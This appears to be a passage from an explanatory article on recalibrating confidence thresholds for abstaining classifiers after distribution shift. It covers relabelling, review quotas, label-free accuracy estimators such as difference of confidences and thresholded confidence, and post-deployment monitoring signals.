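The most reliable repair is to label some outputs from the new source and use them to choose the threshold again. According to *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026), a number of fresh labels proportional to ln(1/δ)/α² is enough to estimate accuracy to within α with probability 1 − δ, so halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 labels are enough to estimate accuracy to within 5 points with 95% confidence, and about 4,600 are enough for 2 points.

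Checking one threshold can take far fewer labels. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted outputs are wrong, a team needs to label 59 randomly chosen accepted outputs if none are wrong, 93 if one is wrong, or 124 if two are. These numbers apply only if the team fixed the threshold before seeing the labels.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for decision systems built on language models, also saves labels when testing several thresholds. It proposes candidate thresholds on half of the labelled data and tests them on the other half, from strictest to most permissive. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. Because the order is fixed in advance, each test can use the full δ. If no threshold passes, the system abstains on everything.

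Resetting a threshold with new labels doesn't make a hard dataset easier, so it may greatly reduce coverage. *Available Guardrails* (2026) simulated a *conditional shift*, in which the inputs look the same but their outcomes change. At a severity of 5%, resetting the threshold with new labels raised the share of accepted answers that were correct to 91.3%, but roughly halved coverage. At 10%, the reset system abstained on everything. Abstaining on everything satisfies any risk limit, so a guarantee means little unless coverage is reported with it.

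If only the mix of classes has changed, a team can reweight its old labelled examples to match the new mix. *Available Guardrails* tested this on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, including some the assistant can't handle. When those made up 30% of requests, only 75.3% of the answers accepted under the old policy were right. Reweighting with the exact mix raised this to 93.5%, with coverage of 45.5%. When nobody knows the new mix, the realistic option is to estimate the weights, which kept more coverage but accepted more mistakes.

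An old threshold may also keep working after a shift, but someone has to test it on the new data or justify it with an assumption about the shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches this conclusion for systems that return a set of possible answers, and it applies here too.

### Fixing the share of cases that people check

A team without new labels can send a fixed share of outputs to people for review, such as the lowest-scoring 20% each day. This requires only the scores and keeps the workload steady, but it doesn't control the risk, which can end up higher than it would under the old threshold.

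In the CIFAR-10 example, the threshold rejected 23.4% of clean images and 36.3% of corrupted ones. If people check only 23.4% of the corrupted images, the system has to accept another 129 answers per 1,000 that the threshold had rejected. About 60% of those answers are wrong, so if the score can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones, the selective risk rises from 8.5% to 17%.

Even a perfect ranking couldn't bring the risk back to 1.5% with this quota. The classifier makes 272 mistakes per 1,000 corrupted images, and people check only 234 images, so at least 38 of the 766 accepted outputs are wrong, a selective risk of about 5%. A fixed share makes sense when the number of reviewers can't change, but the team still needs labels from some accepted outputs to know the error rate.

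### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data from its confidence scores alone. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, their average would equal the accuracy, but classifiers are often overconfident. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) proposed the *difference of confidences*, which uses the fall in average confidence to estimate the fall in accuracy. Suppose the reserve's classifier is 90% accurate on the old cameras, and its average confidence is 95% on those cameras and 83% on the new ones. Confidence has fallen by 12 points, so the estimated accuracy on the new cameras is 78%.

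Guillory and colleagues tested this on 12 types of ImageNet classifier and six natural shifts. Assuming no change in accuracy gave an average error of 23 points. Using the average confidence as the accuracy estimate reduced the error to 9.2 points, and using the simple difference reduced it to 7.2. A version that first learned from corrupted images how confidence and accuracy fall together reduced it to 5.0, but still had an error of 39 points on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A.

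*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates a classifier's error rate on new data with a method called *average thresholded confidence*. The method uses familiar data to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of outputs scoring below it equals the classifier's error rate on that data. The share of new outputs scoring below the same threshold is the estimated error rate on the new data. For example, if the classifier is wrong on 10% of familiar photographs, the threshold is set so that 10% of them score below it. If 24% of the new photographs score below that threshold, the estimated error rate on them is 24%.

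The best version of this method had average errors of 0.8 to 4.9 points on the CIFAR and ImageNet shifts, and 6.6 to 18.3 points on unfamiliar subclasses from BREEDS.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose 90% of the reserve's lynx have spotted coats, as do 30% of its deer, because fawns have spots. The two species are equally common, and the classifier labels spotted animals as lynx and the rest as deer, so it is right 80% of the time. At a new site, 84% of the animals are spotted. If spotted and unspotted animals are each as likely to be lynx as before, the accuracy there is 77%. If the same share of each species is spotted as before, but lynx now make up 90% of the animals, the accuracy is 88%. The unlabelled photographs could be identical in both cases, so we cannot use them to work out which figure is right.

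Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of these estimators, *ODP-Bench*, which covers 10 estimators, 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between the models' estimated and actual accuracies, and counted an estimator as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. The table shows three estimators on six datasets. *Agreement* estimates accuracy from how often different models give the same answer.

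| Shifted data | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Effective estimators (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.991 | 9 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.933 | 0.556 | 0.933 | 4 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.970 | 0.742 | 0.932 | 9 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.669 | 0.341 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Camelyon, new hospital | 0.296 | −0.506 | −0.637 | 2 |
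| CheXpert (X-rays), worst patient group | 0.052 | −0.752 | −0.530 | 1 |

The estimators do well on some corruptions and natural shifts but fail on new cameras and a new hospital, the kinds of change that many users face. At the new hospital, models with higher accuracy estimates from the difference of confidences tended to be less accurate. Yu and colleagues suggest that some of the failures occur because classifiers are overconfident on certain groups. For example, classifiers trained on photographs of celebrities often label blond men as not blond, with high confidence, because most blond people in the training data are women.

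These correlations also don't measure how far the estimates are from the true accuracy. An estimator that overstated every model's accuracy by 15 points could still have a correlation of 1. Such an estimator is good enough for choosing between models, but setting a threshold to meet a risk limit requires the actual error rate.

### Why an accuracy estimate doesn't find the mistakes

An estimate can give the exact number of mistakes without showing which outputs are wrong. Suppose 240 of 1,000 new photographs score below Garg and colleagues' threshold, and the classifier makes 240 mistakes. The estimate is exactly right, but perhaps only 120 of those mistakes are on photographs below the threshold. If the staff reject everything below it, the other 120 mistakes are among the 760 accepted answers, a selective risk of 16%. On familiar data, even random scores would give the right total, because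 the method picks its threshold to match the known error rate.

A team could predict the selective risk by putting the estimated accuracy into the odds formula above. In the CIFAR-10 example, an estimate 5 points too high or too low would give a predicted risk of 6.7% or 10.6% instead of 8.5%. That error may be acceptable, but the calculation also assumes that the threshold accepts the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, which unlabelled data can't confirm. An accuracy estimate is therefore more useful for warning that something has changed than for setting a threshold.

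### What to monitor after deployment

Signals that need no labels are cheap and fast, but each has a blind spot.

| Signal | Labels | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs accepted at each site | none | scores that have moved | new mistakes with ordinary scores |
| Distance of inputs from familiar data | none | new kinds of input | wrong answers on familiar-looking inputs |
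| Estimated accuracy | none | a large general fall | confident mistakes |
| Marks on a random sample of accepted outputs | some | a rise in selective risk | small rises, for a while |

*SHIFT-JEV* uses distance only to decide which threshold applies. It leaves distance out of its risk score, partly because a language model can be confidently wrong on questions that look familiar.

Reviewers already label the rejected outputs, but the harmful mistakes are among the accepted ones, so someone has to label a random sample of accepted outputs too. With both sets of labels, weighted by each group's share of all outputs, a team can also recompute error AUROC and see whether the predictor's ranking has got worse or the base model is just making more mistakes.

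Small audits detect only large changes quickly. Suppose staff mark 100 accepted outputs each week and raise an alarm if at least five are wrong. When 1.5% of accepted outputs are wrong, this rule causes about one false alarm a year. If the error rate jumps to 8.5%, the first audit has a 93% chance of raising the alarm, but if the rate only doubles to 3%, the chance is 18%. *Available Guardrails* found a similar delay, with its monitoring detecting a conditional shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks.

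Some changes call for a new test even when every signal looks normal:

- **A new base model.** Updating or fine-tuning it changes which outputs are wrong, and it can change the activations that a probe reads.
- **A new source or task.** This includes a new camera, scanner, hospital or programming language.
- **New processing.** Image compression or lower numerical precision can change the scores without anyone touching the model.
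- **A new definition of a right answer.** If a hospital changes its diagnostic criteria, the same scans need different answers, and no check on the scans alone can detect it.

An alarm from any of the signals should also lead to a new test. Until that test is done, the system can use a stricter threshold. After an alarm, *SHIFT-JEV* uses the stricter of two thresholds, one tested on familiar data and one on data chosen to imitate a shift. It offers no guarantee for unseen shifts, so where a mistake could do serious harm, people should check every output until the new test is done.
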